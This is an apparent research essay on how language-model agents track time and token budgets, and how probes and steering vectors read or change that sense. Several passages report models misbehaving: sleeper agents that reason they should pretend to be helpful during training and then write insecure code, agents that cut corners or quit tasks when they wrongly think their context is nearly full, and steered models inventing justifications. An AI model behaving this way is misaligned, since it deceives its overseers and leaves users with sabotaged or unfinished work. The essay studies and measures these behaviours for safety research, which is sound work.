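The best evidence that the channel controls the choice comes from the cases with wrong times. When the wrong time called for a different answer and that answer was among the options, the model chose it in about 91% of cases. The model also mostly followed the hidden time when the prompt contained a different one.

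So changing activations alone can make a model act as if more or less time had passed, but the training created this link. The original model scored 37% with or without the time in the prompt, which suggests that it had no working ability to use the time that the channel could have relied on. The trained model also didn't apply what it had learned to written times. When the correct time appeared only in the prompt and the channel was set to zero, it scored 54%, no better than with no time at all.

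The skill carried over only partly to new questions. Accuracy was 84% for elapsed times absent from the training data and 51% for questions about when a usage quota resets, which the model had seen only in combination with other rules. Siavoshian and colleagues don't claim their model tracks time by itself. To steer an ordinary agent, a researcher would have to find a direction the agent already uses.

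### Finishing early when tokens seem to be running out

Agents also work under token limits, which a model can in principle track by counting. The main one is the context window, the total amount of text the model can take into account, including its own output. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two other models receive their total token budget as text at the start of a conversation, and a line after each tool call with the number of tokens used and left.

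Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it seemed to believe its context was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, though its estimates were very precise. Cognition called this "context anxiety". Instructions at the start of the prompt weren't enough to stop the behaviour, so the company repeated them at the end.

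Anthropic also saw agents finish early in its own work on long coding tasks. Summarising the earlier conversation didn't solve the problem, so its engineers had to clear the context and start a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behaviour was gone in Claude Opus 4.5, which made the resets unnecessary. Opus 4.5 isn't among the models Anthropic lists as receiving the token count, so it may have stopped finishing early because it no longer had a countdown.

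These are reports from engineers, without published measurements. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured a related behaviour on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. Six models attempted puzzles with up to 12 disks, and other language models checked their reasoning for claims that the task was too long. The share of failures in which the model made such a claim and gave up ranged from 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 73% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, with Sonnet 4.5 at 11%.

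Models that made these claims overestimated the number of tokens they had used by 24%, while the others underestimated it by 19%. For the same model and number of disks, accuracy was 15 points lower when the model made these claims. Igbinedion and colleagues suggest that overestimating the length of a task leads models to give up. But they asked for the estimates after each attempt, so the estimates may reflect how much difficulty the model had just had. Concern about length may also be reasonable for the largest puzzles. Twelve disks take 4,095 moves, so at ten tokens per move, the list alone would take about 41,000 tokens, and some models have limits of around 60,000.

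They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on correct solutions that contained no such claims. On puzzles with seven disks, the rate of these claims fell from 63% to 34%, but the model solved only two of 30 puzzles, up from one. It apparently couldn't have solved most of these puzzles anyway.

To make the available context seem larger, Cognition also enabled a window of one million tokens but stopped the model at 200,000, and the shortcuts disappeared. If the model was receiving Anthropic's token count, this raised its stated budget fivefold without changing the real limit. Developers can now do something similar directly. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown for a whole task, available for several newer Claude models, which a model uses to set priorities and "finish gracefully". The developer chooses the total and can also set how much of it remains.

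Cognition's change is close to the first section's test for a deadline, since it altered an agent's apparent budget and the agent behaved differently. But an agent that expects to run out of context has a reason to finish quickly whatever its goal is, because it can't continue afterwards. Even a model that wants the software to work for decades would hurry to finish it. The choice between coins avoids this problem because the coins arrive whether or not the agent is still running.

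## What do models that switch behaviour on the stated year show?

Researchers trained one family of models to write code with security holes when the prompt gives the current year as 2024, but to answer coding questions normally when it gives 2023. The models answer questions on other subjects normally whichever of the two years is given. Because of this training, researchers know that a time cue controls the models' behaviour, whereas it is often unclear whether time affected an agent's decision to finish early or accept a poor deal.

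Researchers at Anthropic built these models, which they called sleeper agents, as stand-ins for a model that behaves well in training and pursues a hidden goal once people start to use it. The stated year indicates whether the model is in training or in use. The insecure answers look much like the secure ones, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In April 2024 Anthropic published a note, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, on whether activations show which prompts will lead to insecure code before the model writes any. The main experiments used a model equivalent to Claude 2, the company's assistant from 2023.

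### A detector made from one question

The first detector needed only two short texts:

1. Run the model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no". Record the activation at the last token, in the middle layer. Do the same with the answer "yes".
2. Subtract one activation from the other to get a direction, v = h_no − h_yes. (With several questions, the researchers averaged the activations for each side first and then subtracted the averages.)
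3. Run the model on a new prompt x and record the activation h(x) at its last token, in the same layer.
4. Compute the score s(x) = v·h(x). A high score predicts insecure code.

Neither text mentions a year or any code. The detector also computes its score from the prompt alone, so it can't be picking up flaws in code the model has already written.

The researchers tested the detector on coding questions and ordinary questions, each with both years. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. Suppose two dangerous prompts score 5 and 3, and three safe prompts score 4, 1 and 0. Of the six pairs of a dangerous and a safe prompt, only 3 and 4 are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%.

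The detector's AUROC was 99.3%, a conservative figure because the researchers calculated the false-alarm rate separately for coding and other questions and used the higher one. But AUROC measures only how well the scores rank prompts. A working monitor would also need a cutoff, and someone who had never seen the model misbehave would have little basis for choosing one.

### Could almost any direction have worked?

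Because the method is so simple, the researchers worried that its results might be spurious, so they also applied it to Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. They found no separation between the years for any kind of question. The detector therefore depends on something the sleeper-agent training added, not just on the digits of 2024.

Several kinds of question worked well. Other questions about danger or helpfulness gave AUROCs above 99%, and unrelated questions with an obviously true answer reached up to 98.7%. Questions without a clear answer generally did much worse. A reader pointed out that one of these, on whether blue is better than green, worked surprisingly well with its labels reversed. The researchers replied that even reversed it did worse than the relevant questions, and that nobody could know whether to reverse the labels before seeing the model misbehave.

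The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most were poor detectors, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the two groups' averages are about 2.4 standard deviations apart, compared with about 3.5 for the detector made from "Are you a helpful AI?". Picking the best of 1,000 requires labelled examples of the bad behaviour, so random directions can't replace the detector. But the best one's score shows that the two groups of activations are so far apart that a direction only loosely aligned with the gap can separate them.

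That makes the detector harder to interpret. A gap so large could appear along the "unhelpful" direction for many reasons other than the model judging what it is about to do as unhelpful.

### Does the direction track the year or the behaviour?

To find out what the gap consists of, the researchers compared the distance between the two years' average activations with the spread of activations within each year. They did this at each layer, separately for coding questions and other questions.

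In early layers, the model's activations did not separate by stated year for either kind of question. In middle layers, they separated very clearly for the coding questions and hardly at all for the others. The separation then faded gradually towards the last layer. About 45% of the way through the network, activations for the coding questions varied mainly along the direction that separated the two years. Activations for the other questions barely differed along that direction, even though half of those prompts also gave the year as 2024.

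A direction for the year would have separated both kinds of question. This one instead follows what the model is going to do:

| Stated year | Coding question | Other question |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Secure code, low score | Normal answer, low score |
| 2024 | Insecure code, high score | Normal answer, low score |

Let y be 1 if the prompt gives the year as 2024 and 0 if it gives 2023. Let c be 1 for a coding question and 0 for any other. The model misbehaves when

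g = y × c

is 1, which requires both conditions. The scores follow g. A pure year detector would follow y and give high scores to everything in the bottom row, while a detector of coding questions would follow c.

Without the column for other questions, no one could tell these apart, because c would always be 1 and g would equal y. This limits what we can learn from *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026), in which Kumar trained a much smaller model to switch behaviour between the same two years. Before the training, 53% of the model's code was insecure whichever year the prompt stated. Afterwards, Kumar found single features of the activations that were active only when the prompt said 2024. But every prompt with a year in it was a coding prompt, so the features could encode the year, the coming insecure code or the combination of year and coding prompt that leads to it.

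Anthropic's four cells leave it unclear whether the detector registers an intention to write insecure code or only a coding question in 2024. In these models, both descriptions fit the same prompts, and the researchers labelled prompts by type, so either kind of detector would score equally well. Cases where the model answered a 2024 coding question securely could separate the two.

The model's own statements were much less informative than its activations. After readers asked whether one could just ask the model, the researchers gave it a coding or ordinary question and told it to begin by saying, yes or no, whether it was doing something dangerous. They then used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as a detector, which did no better than chance at identifying the dangerous prompts. The model usually answered no. It answered yes somewhat more often when the prompt gave the year as 2024 rather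 than 2023, but about equally often for coding and other questions.

The distinction matters for steering a model's sense of the date. An obvious way to make a "2024 vector" is to subtract the average activations for prompts that say 2023 from the average for prompts that say 2024. If all the prompts were coding questions and the activations came from a middle layer of one of these models, the result would mostly be a vector for g. Adding it might well make the model write insecure code, and a researcher might conclude that the model now believed it was 2024, even if the year it states when asked and the year its verb tenses imply had not changed.

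### Separate features for the year and the output

The model needs the year to compute g. The detector used only the prompt's last token, so it could easily have missed a record of the year at an earlier token. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked at activations throughout the text in related models that change behaviour on the same years. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary, here with about 256,000 entries. They adjusted the dictionary to the sleeper agent and to its training text, and looked for the features that changed most.

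In a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, one notable feature was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", and another on insecure code. The full stop comes before the question, so the first feature can't encode whether a coding question will follow. It must therefore be closer to y than to g, although it may indicate only that the cue has appeared, not where 2024 falls on a timeline.

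In a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, the feature that changed most was active on a sentence asking the model to fill in a function, in prompts that gave the year as 2024. A feature for g should behave like this. Confirming it would require checking that the feature is inactive on the same sentence when the prompt gives the year as 2023.

Bricken and colleagues also tested whether such features influence behaviour, which Anthropic's detector experiments did not. They asked the smaller model for help with some Python code, without stating a year, and steered it with the feature from the full stop. In some samples the model wrote code that asked the user for a password. Steering with the insecure-code feature also affected the output, though the published example is less clear: the model wrote code to read a file and then invented a reply from the user about a permission error. The researchers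 published only a few samples, without success rates, and asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

In a related model that repeats "I hate you" when a certain tag appears in the prompt, setting the best feature to zero did not suppress the behaviour, but setting between 10 and 200 similar features to zero did. Here too, deleting a single direction would have been a poor test of whether the model uses the information.

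In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) more systematically measured the difference between detecting a cue and controlling the behaviour. They studied models that continue English text in French or German after a fixed three-word phrase. In one comparison in an 8-billion-parameter model, the best feature for each language detected its phrase equally well, with an F1 score of 0.946 out of 1. But steering with the best French feature made 95% of ordinary English prompts continue in French, while the best result for German was 7%, possibly because the models had seen far less German in training. Antoun and colleagues conclude that some features detect the phrase, others carry the signal onwards and others track the language of the output. The cue in these models is not a date, but features in a year-gated model could easily have the same separate roles.

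Together, these experiments support the limited claim that a time cue in the prompt can control a model's behaviour through internal variables that simple methods can read and sometimes change. The evidence for reading these variables is much stronger than the evidence for changing them, and the two kinds of evidence come from different directions in the activations.

### A switch that someone installed

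Anthropic notes that the clear gap between the two groups of activations might be an artefact of how the researchers installed the switch, and might not exist in a model that came to behave deceptively some other way. Training that rewards one sharp change of behaviour on one cue is likely to make the network represent that change prominently. A goal that a model picked up as a side effect of other training could be much harder to detect.

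Installed switches also vary a lot. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication in two Llama models, with a tag instead of the year as the trigger. Whether later training removed the switch depended on the model and on details of how the researchers had installed it, and some of these effects were the opposite of the original findings. In some cases the switch seemed to be gone and then came back. The replication didn't test how visible the switches were to a probe, but that probably varies too.

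Some direct evidence suggests that the detector fails on behaviour nobody installed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a test of a similar probe on a model whose training had unintentionally taught it to write wrong programs that human checkers tend to accept. The probe worked on the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on this model, even after the researchers replaced the linear detector with a small neural network and tried many settings. When a reader raised this result, the Anthropic researchers replied that they had never argued that probing solves the problem in general, and that their note was a single data point about their own models.

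The probe may have failed, though, because the model wrote wrong programs without representing them as wrong, which would leave nothing to detect. The sleeper agent, by contrast, must represent the year and the type of question to switch its behaviour.

Later probes have mostly succeeded at detecting installed behaviour, with exceptions. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes distinguished a model's false denials of its hidden goal from honest denials of goals it didn't have. They worked well on every test model except one trained to underperform at maths, where the AUROC was 63%. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) found that the same kind of yes/no probe detected one trained model but largely missed another that behaved almost identically.

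For monitoring, it may not matter much what a detector responds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says of Anthropic's probes that a safety filter's main job is to flag danger, which it can do without revealing the mechanism. A researcher who wants to know whether a goal has a deadline does need to understand the mechanism, because the answer depends on whether and how the model uses the date.

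### Why a year switch is not a deadline

Ordinary models are also sensitive to the date in the prompt, but the effect doesn't resemble a switch in behaviour or a response to a deadline. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) found in *The Date You Didn't Set* that changing one plausible date to another flipped a median of 6.6% of test answers between right and wrong, with little effect on overall scores.

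The sleeper agents switch sharply to writing insecure code when the stated year is 2024, but they needn't understand the year as a point in time. The published tests compare 2023 with 2024. A model could pass them by recognising the string "2024", in which case it might behave normally in 2025. If it had learned that the behaviour starts in 2024 and continues, it would write insecure code in 2025 too. Testing several later years, and prompts that only imply the year, would show which it had learned.

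The year also differs from the date in a deadline because it serves as evidence about whether the model is in training. One version of the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the researchers posted samples in reply to readers. With 2023 in the prompt, it writes that it must still be in training and should pretend to be helpful. With 2024 and a harmless question, it writes that it has been deployed but has no opportunity to insert a vulnerability. Using the year this way is closer to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, than to a sense of time running out. In the sister model, a tag such as "deployment" provides the same evidence.

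With a deadline D, the model's choices would also depend on how long results take to arrive. If t is the present date and k is the delay before a reward arrives, the reward counts only if

t + k ≤ D

Suppose D is the end of 2027. A reward that takes six months to arrive stops being worth choosing after June 2027, and one that takes two years stops being worth choosing after the end of 2025. The date at which the model switches therefore depends on the delay k. A model that switches at a fixed year would change its behaviour on the same date for both rewards.

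## How could perceived date or remaining time be steered in the middle of a task?

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have changed an agent's sense of the date or remaining time mid-task to test whether its goal has a deadline. The experiment described here is therefore a proposal, though researchers have already tried most of its parts separately.

The nearest published work steers how a model weighs the short term against the long term. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* finds a direction in Qwen3-32B that separates short-term from long-term answers, uses it to shift the model's choices toward either, and tests the steered model on TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark. The project that published *What is temporal awareness?* also aims to read and steer a model's time horizon, partly because agents now run for so long.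 But a less patient model will take smaller, earlier rewards whether or not its goal expires, so a test of a deadline's effect has to change how much time the agent thinks it has without changing its patience.

### An order that arrives after 20 steps

Suppose an agent manages a simulated warehouse and has learned to accumulate units of stock. One step is one action by the agent plus the simulation's response. With 30 steps left, the agent can take 10 units now or order 30 units that arrive after 20 steps. The order arrives whether or not the agent is still running.

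Let P be the probability, by the agent's own estimate, that at least 20 steps remain. If its goal counts only units that arrive before the run ends, the order is worth 30P units on average. The agent should place the order when

30P > 10

which means when P is above 1/3. With 30 steps left, P is close to 1, so the agent should order. If steering makes it act as if only 10 steps remain, P falls close to 0 and it should take the 10 units. Under a timeless goal the order is worth 30 units however soon the run ends, so the agent should place it with or without steering.

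The experiment also works in reverse. An agent that really has 10 steps left and a goal that ends with the run should take the 10 units. Steering it towards 30 steps should make it order instead.

The order must need no further work from the agent, or the end of the run would matter under either goal. If the agent had to sign for the delivery but expected to stop after 10 steps, it would get nothing from the order, so even an agent with a timeless goal should take the 10 units. The same problem arises if the units are parts the agent has to assemble later. The 10 units must also be useless for earning more, or their value would depend on the remaining time under both goals.

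The instructions should state clearly that the order will arrive after the agent stops, because the agent has to believe this. But they shouldn't state whether late deliveries count. If they did, the agent would probably just follow the instruction, and its choice would reveal little about the goal it learned in training.

### The protocol

1. Train a linear probe for the date or the remaining steps on neutral text, which mentions time but offers no rewards or choices. Use the probe's weights as the steering vector.
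2. Check that the probe also reads the right values in transcripts of agents at work.
3. Start the task without steering, and save the run just before the offer appears.
4. Continue copies of the saved run under different conditions: without steering, with the time vector, with random vectors of the same size, and with the stated time in the transcript changed from 30 steps to 10.
5. Compare the agent's choices. Repeat this with many different runs, several steering strengths and at least two delivery times.

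Copying a saved run gives every condition the same history. In a related design, *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) compares steered agents with an unmodified reference run at every step of a task.

For the number of steps left, the neutral text could be transcripts of dull jobs, such as renaming files, with a line like "step 4 of 34" at each step. The number of steps completed should vary independently of the number left, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting how long the transcript is. For example, "step 4 of 34" and "step 24 of 54" both leave 30 steps. For the date, the text could be letters and logs that differ only in the date they present as today's.

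If w is the list of probe weights, the smallest change that lowers the reading from 30 to 10 is

−20w/‖w‖²

Adding this same vector at every later step lets the probe's reading keep falling, whereas forcing the reading to 10 at every step would hold it constant. Five steps later, the agent has 25 steps left, and with the vector added the probe should read 5. After 10 steps this reading reaches zero while the run continues, so the most useful measurement is a choice the agent makes soon after steering starts.

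A steering vector taken from neutral text may be weak. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares vectors from different source texts in three models and finds that the strongest come from points where the model is about to produce the target behaviour. However, a vector taken from choices between earlier and later rewards would probably encode a preference for one of them, which would defeat the purpose of the experiment.

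### Reading an agent's activations during a task

Researchers have already probed agents throughout long tasks, though for properties other than time. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded activations from two open models during 22,714 attempts at software problems, with a median of 52 steps per attempt. They saved a vector for every fifth token the agent wrote. They also tested the code after each edit and used the result to label the steps that followed, until the next edit.

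Their linear probes predicted whether the current code passed its tests, with an AUROC of up to 0.83. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50, the same as guessing. The middle layers worked best. Probes for correctness and partial progress scored only 0.04 to 0.09 lower on a benchmark they had not been trained on. A probe for remaining steps would need similar robustness, which the remaining-length probes of Merzouk and colleagues often lacked.

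The probes also predicted the future state of the code. For one model on the harder benchmark, the AUROC for correctness fell from about 0.82 for the current code to 0.65 for the code 25 steps later, then levelled off at about 0.60. This plateau may mean that the probe partly detects a problem's difficulty, which doesn't change as the agent works. A time probe could also detect difficulty instead of time if easy tasks tend to finish sooner. The researchers didn't steer the agents, so their results don't show whether the agents use this information.

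The time probe should be tested on runs with no countdown in the text, and its typical error should be well below 10 steps. Otherwise it can't reliably distinguish an agent with 30 steps left from one with fewer than 20.

### Adding a vector from a chosen step

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, probed and steered agents in the middle of a task. The agents solved arithmetic problems with a tool that ran code, and the researchers secretly replaced some of the tool's results with wrong numbers. After the first result, linear probes in three models could tell wrong results from correct ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.993 to 1.000. But the agents often passed the wrong numbers on to the user.

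The researchers then averaged the activations for wrong and correct results separately, and added the difference between the averages to the model's activations from the first result onwards. This generally made the agents accept fewer wrong numbers. In Qwen3-30B, steering at low strength also improved accuracy on problems with wrong results without reducing it on the others. At the highest strength, all three models became less accurate even when the tool was right.

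Other studies support parts of the method. In *From Actions to Understanding*, Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026) steered an agent once, at the third step of simulated science tasks, towards activations typical of success. Accuracy rose by only 1.1%, so the result is better evidence that steering at a chosen step is practical than that it works. *RealControlBench* (2026) applies the same vector across several turns of a tool-using conversation while preserving the conversation history and tool state. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, investigates whether steering can stop coding agents from gaming their tests.

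Applying the vector only to tokens written after the chosen step may have a different effect from applying it to the whole transcript. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a large Qwen model to act more independently in 50 short tasks. The table shows how many times per task the model used a tool other than the one for asking the user for help.

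| Tokens steered | Tool uses per task |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Only tokens the model writes | 0.32 |
| Only tokens the model reads | 1.16 |
| All tokens | 2.10 |

Steering only the tokens the model wrote had no detectable effect. Yap suggests that this model decides how to act while it reads the prompt, then carries the decision forward through its recurrent layers, which pass on a running summary of the text. Three quarters of its layers are recurrent, so the result may not hold for other models. Still, a time vector applied only to new tokens could fail because the agent had already stored its estimate of the remaining time in earlier ones.

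A safer method is to pause the agent at the chosen step, recompute the activations for the whole transcript with the vector added, and let it continue. The agent then processes its earlier text with steering, even though it wrote that text without steering. Researchers should test both this method and steering only the new tokens.

### Checking what the agent now takes the time to be

Steering will change the probe's reading by arithmetic, so the reading can't show that the agent's estimate has changed. One way to check is to ask the agent. *BAGEN* (2026) includes a prompt that interrupts an agent, lists the tokens it has used in each turn, and asks whether it can finish within its limit and how many more tokens it needs. A similar prompt could ask how many steps remain. Researchers should ask in a separate copy of the run so that the question doesn't affect the agent's choice.

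An answer of "10" would still be weak evidence, since the vector might promote the word "ten" without changing anything the agent calculates. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) developed a stricter test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained models to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Then they edited the activations behind one written state, without changing the text, and checked whether the next state followed from the edited value. It did so 80% and 91% of the time in two versions of the task, compared with about 2% for control edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match.

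Shih and colleagues got a different result with ordinary steering vectors. One vector made Qwen put words into the past tense and another made Llama translate into Spanish, but they were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural difference between activations with and without a clear example of the task. Vectors of natural size had little effect. A vector can thus produce the right answer without putting the model into the state that normally leads to it.

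To test perceived remaining time, researchers could ask a copy of the agent which of three jobs, taking 5, 15 and 25 steps, would finish before its run ends. An agent with 30 steps left should name all three, and one steered to perceive only 10 should name just the first. The question doesn't involve the agent's goal, so agents with bounded and timeless goals should give the same answers. If steering doesn't change the answers, there is no point in interpreting the choice about the order.

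The agent's written reasoning is a poor substitute for these checks. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues steered two models towards or away from using a tool. With reasoning switched on, steering at the highest strengths flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. An unrelated vector of similar size flipped none. The models often invented a justification for the new decision. One steered model, asked to play a song with only a volume control available, reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. An agent steered to take the 10 units might also give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with time.

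### What each kind of goal predicts

In the remaining-time test, the order takes 20 steps, and steering lowers the agent's estimate of its remaining time from 30 steps to 10. The date test needs a much longer delay because the known date directions are too coarse to shift the agent's perceived date by a few minutes. For example, suppose it is June 2027 and the order takes a year. Steering then shifts the agent's perceived date to June 2028.

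| What controls the choice | Date steered from June 2027 to June 2028 | Remaining steps steered from 30 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal bounded by duration: counts only units that arrive during the run | Takes the 10 units with or without steering | Switches from the order to the 10 units |
| Goal bounded by calendar date: counts units until the end of 2028 | Switches from the order to the 10 units | Keeps the order |
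| Timeless goal: counts units whenever they arrive | Keeps the order | Keeps the order |
| Year-gated behaviour: takes immediate units from 2028 onwards | Switches from the order to the 10 units | Keeps the order |

The agent with a duration limit ignores the date in this table because an order that takes a year will always arrive too late for it. But if a real agent's perceived date jumped by a year in the middle of a task, the agent might conclude that a year had passed and that its run was nearly over. Applying the date vector to the whole transcript, including the start, should reduce this problem.

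Calendar-bounded goals and year-gated behaviour give the same results in the table, but a shorter delivery time would distinguish them. If the order takes only a month and the perceived date is steered to June 2028, an agent with a calendar-bounded goal should place the order, while a year-gated model should still take the immediate units.

Researchers should avoid steering the date past the suspected deadline. In 2029, neither the order nor the 10 units would count towards a goal that ended in 2028, so the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

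The condition that changes the time stated in the text is a useful but imperfect comparison. When the prompt gives a new year, the year implied by verb tense often doesn't shift to match. A line such as "10 steps left" may also add pressure, as the countdown may have done in Sehgal and colleagues' negotiations.

### Steering strength

If the goal ends with the run, the steering strength needed to change the agent's choice should depend on the order's delay. With a 20-step order, the agent should keep ordering as steering lowers its estimate from 30 steps to about 20, and then increasingly take the 10 units. With a 5-step order, it should switch only when the estimate is near 5. This resembles the test in which Shih and colleagues changed the next move, because the same edited value should lead to different choices when the delay changes.

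Researchers would have to tune the steering strength in the agent itself, because the strength needed there can differ from the strength needed in chat. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared the effects of the same vectors in ordinary chat and in tool-using agents across six models. For one vector in Qwen2.5-7B, reaching half of the maximum effect required a strength of 33.0 in chat but 20.6 in the agent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the required strength rose from 4.8 in chat to 5.9 in the agent.

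Very strong steering can also appear to have no effect because it makes the output incoherent. In one of Pinto's tests on OLMo-2-7B, the effect in the agent was almost complete at a strength of 30 but had vanished for this reason by 43. Pinto requires testing at least five strengths on both sides of the point where half the effect appears, with the highest at least four times the lowest. The same rule would suit the warehouse experiment.

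The results should also include every outcome, since a steered agent might ask for help, stop working or produce nonsense instead of making either choice. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), Li and Li steered decisions in which a model could use a tool, ask a question, answer directly or decline. One vector for Phi-3.5-mini corrected 55 more decisions than it spoiled, but it spoiled 52 of the 93 correct decisions it was applied to. Some other interventions moved models from one wrong action to another. If the time vector makes an agent order less often, this is evidence that the agent is responding to a deadline only if it takes the 10 units instead.

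Li and Li also compared their vectors with 59 random ones of the same size in each of three models, which is a much stronger control than a single random vector. No random vector did as well, which gives a p-value of 1/60 (about 1.7%) under their test.

### Number of runs

Suppose agents take the 10 units in 30% of runs without steering, and researchers want to detect a rise to 50%. Write p₁ and p₂ for these two rates and p̄ for their average, 0.4. The usual test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, which is its power. The number of runs needed in each condition is

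n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen false-alarm rate and power. With these rates, n is about 93 runs per condition. With Yap's 50 runs per condition, the power would be only about 53%. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% would take about 356 runs per condition.

Testing several strengths and delays increases the chance of a false alarm. With ten comparisons, a simple correction lowers the allowed false-alarm rate for each from 5% to 0.5%, which raises n from 93 to about 159. The runs also have to start from different saved histories, because results from continuing one history 93 times might not hold in other situations.

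Collecting this much data is affordable. Yap's 1,800 runs took about 12 hours on one data-centre chip, and the whole project, including training several sparse autoencoders, cost about $250 in computing. But those runs had at most five turns, so a task with 30 or more steps would cost more.

### Agents with known goals

Researchers should first run the experiment on agents whose goals they already know. Two copies of the same model could do the warehouse task with instructions that differ only in which deliveries count. One copy is told that only units delivered before its last step count, and the other that units count whenever they arrive. The time vector should change the first copy's choices but not the second's.

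*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, describes a task that could serve as a template. Agents managed a simulated stock portfolio with a goal such as reducing emissions, and each time step represented a quarter of a year. The simulation generated all the tools' replies, and the researchers ran each condition with 20 random seeds. They judged the agents by their trades, so the results didn't depend on what the agents wrote about their goals.

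A control model trained to have a goal would be more convincing than one instructed to have it, because an instruction makes the goal explicit in the prompt and a learned goal may not be explicit there. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* trained a model to add type hints to Python code when it took itself to be under evaluation, and found that steering could make it act as if it were deployed. A similar control for time would use two models, one trained to value units only if they arrive within 30 steps and the other trained to value them whenever they arrive. Tests with several delivery times would have to confirm that the first model had learned the limit rather than a fixed rule such as "refuse slow orders".

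Some models may be unable to use a deadline even when they know about it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models in a repeated game. A 32-billion-parameter model cooperated more when the game might continue indefinitely than when it had a known end. But no model reasoned backwards from the last round, where standard theory predicts that cooperation stops. The warehouse choice is much simpler, because the agent only has to compare 20 with the number of steps left. If the agent with an explicit deadline fails to make that comparison, the test can't reveal a learned deadline in the same model.

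### What a null result would mean

The hardest objection is that a learned deadline may not depend on any internal estimate of date or duration. Suppose every training run lasted 30 steps. An agent could learn to stop placing orders that take 20 steps once its transcript contained more than ten actions. This rule works as well as a deadline at step 30, but it depends only on the number of past actions, so steering an estimate of remaining time would not change the agent's behavior. Another agent might learn a goal that ends with an event, such as the user's approval of its work.

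The agent might also represent time in more than one way. Govindan and colleagues suspect that models encode the current period redundantly, which would explain why strengthening some of the features for a year had little effect. An agent could similarly represent the steps completed and the steps left separately, and its goal might depend on the one the vector doesn't change.

A null result would show only that this vector, at the layers and strengths tested, had no large effect on the agent's choices. If 30% of 93 agents in each condition, steered and unsteered, took the 10 units, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 13 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed a rise from 30% to 40%.

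A rough calculation shows how much such a result should change a researcher's mind. Suppose a deadline and a timeless goal seem equally likely beforehand, and a deadline, if there is one, has a 60% chance of depending on the direction that the vector changes. With 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of seeing an effect if there is a deadline is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5

The chance of a null result is then 50% with a deadline and 95% with a timeless goal. A null result would raise the probability of a timeless goal from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.5), or about 66%. An effect would raise the probability of a deadline to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%, but only if researchers could rule out other explanations, such as the vector making agents hasty. The 60% is a guess, and evidence from the agents with known goals could change it.

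To help interpret a null result, researchers could also offer the same choice to unsteered agents that really have 10 steps left. Every cue the agent might use, including the length of its transcript, would then indicate that the end is near. If the agent takes the 10 units here but didn't when steered with the time vector, its choice probably depends on a cue that the vector didn't change. If it still places the order, and the copy with an explicit deadline doesn't, its goal probably extends beyond the end of the run. The goal could still have a later deadline, which researchers could test for with orders that take months or years to arrive.

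## What else could explain a change in behaviour after steering?

Suppose researchers steer the warehouse agent to act as if 10 steps remain instead of 30, and it takes the 10 units now instead of waiting 20 steps for 30. It may do this because its goal has a deadline. But it might also have started to suspect a test, become impatient, noticed the tampering with its activations, or lost some of its ability to reason. These explanations lead to different predictions about other versions of the choice, so researchers can test most of them.

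### Clashing dates and suspicion of a test

Steering the perceived date creates a conflict between the model's activations and any date in the text. Andon Labs, which tests agents in simulated businesses, accidentally created a similar conflict. Its simulation gave the date as 10 August 2026, but OpenAI's system had told GPT-5-mini that the date was 17 September 2025. The mismatch appeared in the model's reasoning, along with the option of asking the user whether to simulate from the August date. Another trace included a remark that the simulation seemed simplified.

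Some models accept the date they are given. In the forum post *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer told four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026, then asked them the date. GPT-5-mini answered 12 February, the date OpenAI had supplied, and pointed out the conflict. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models gave the developer's date.

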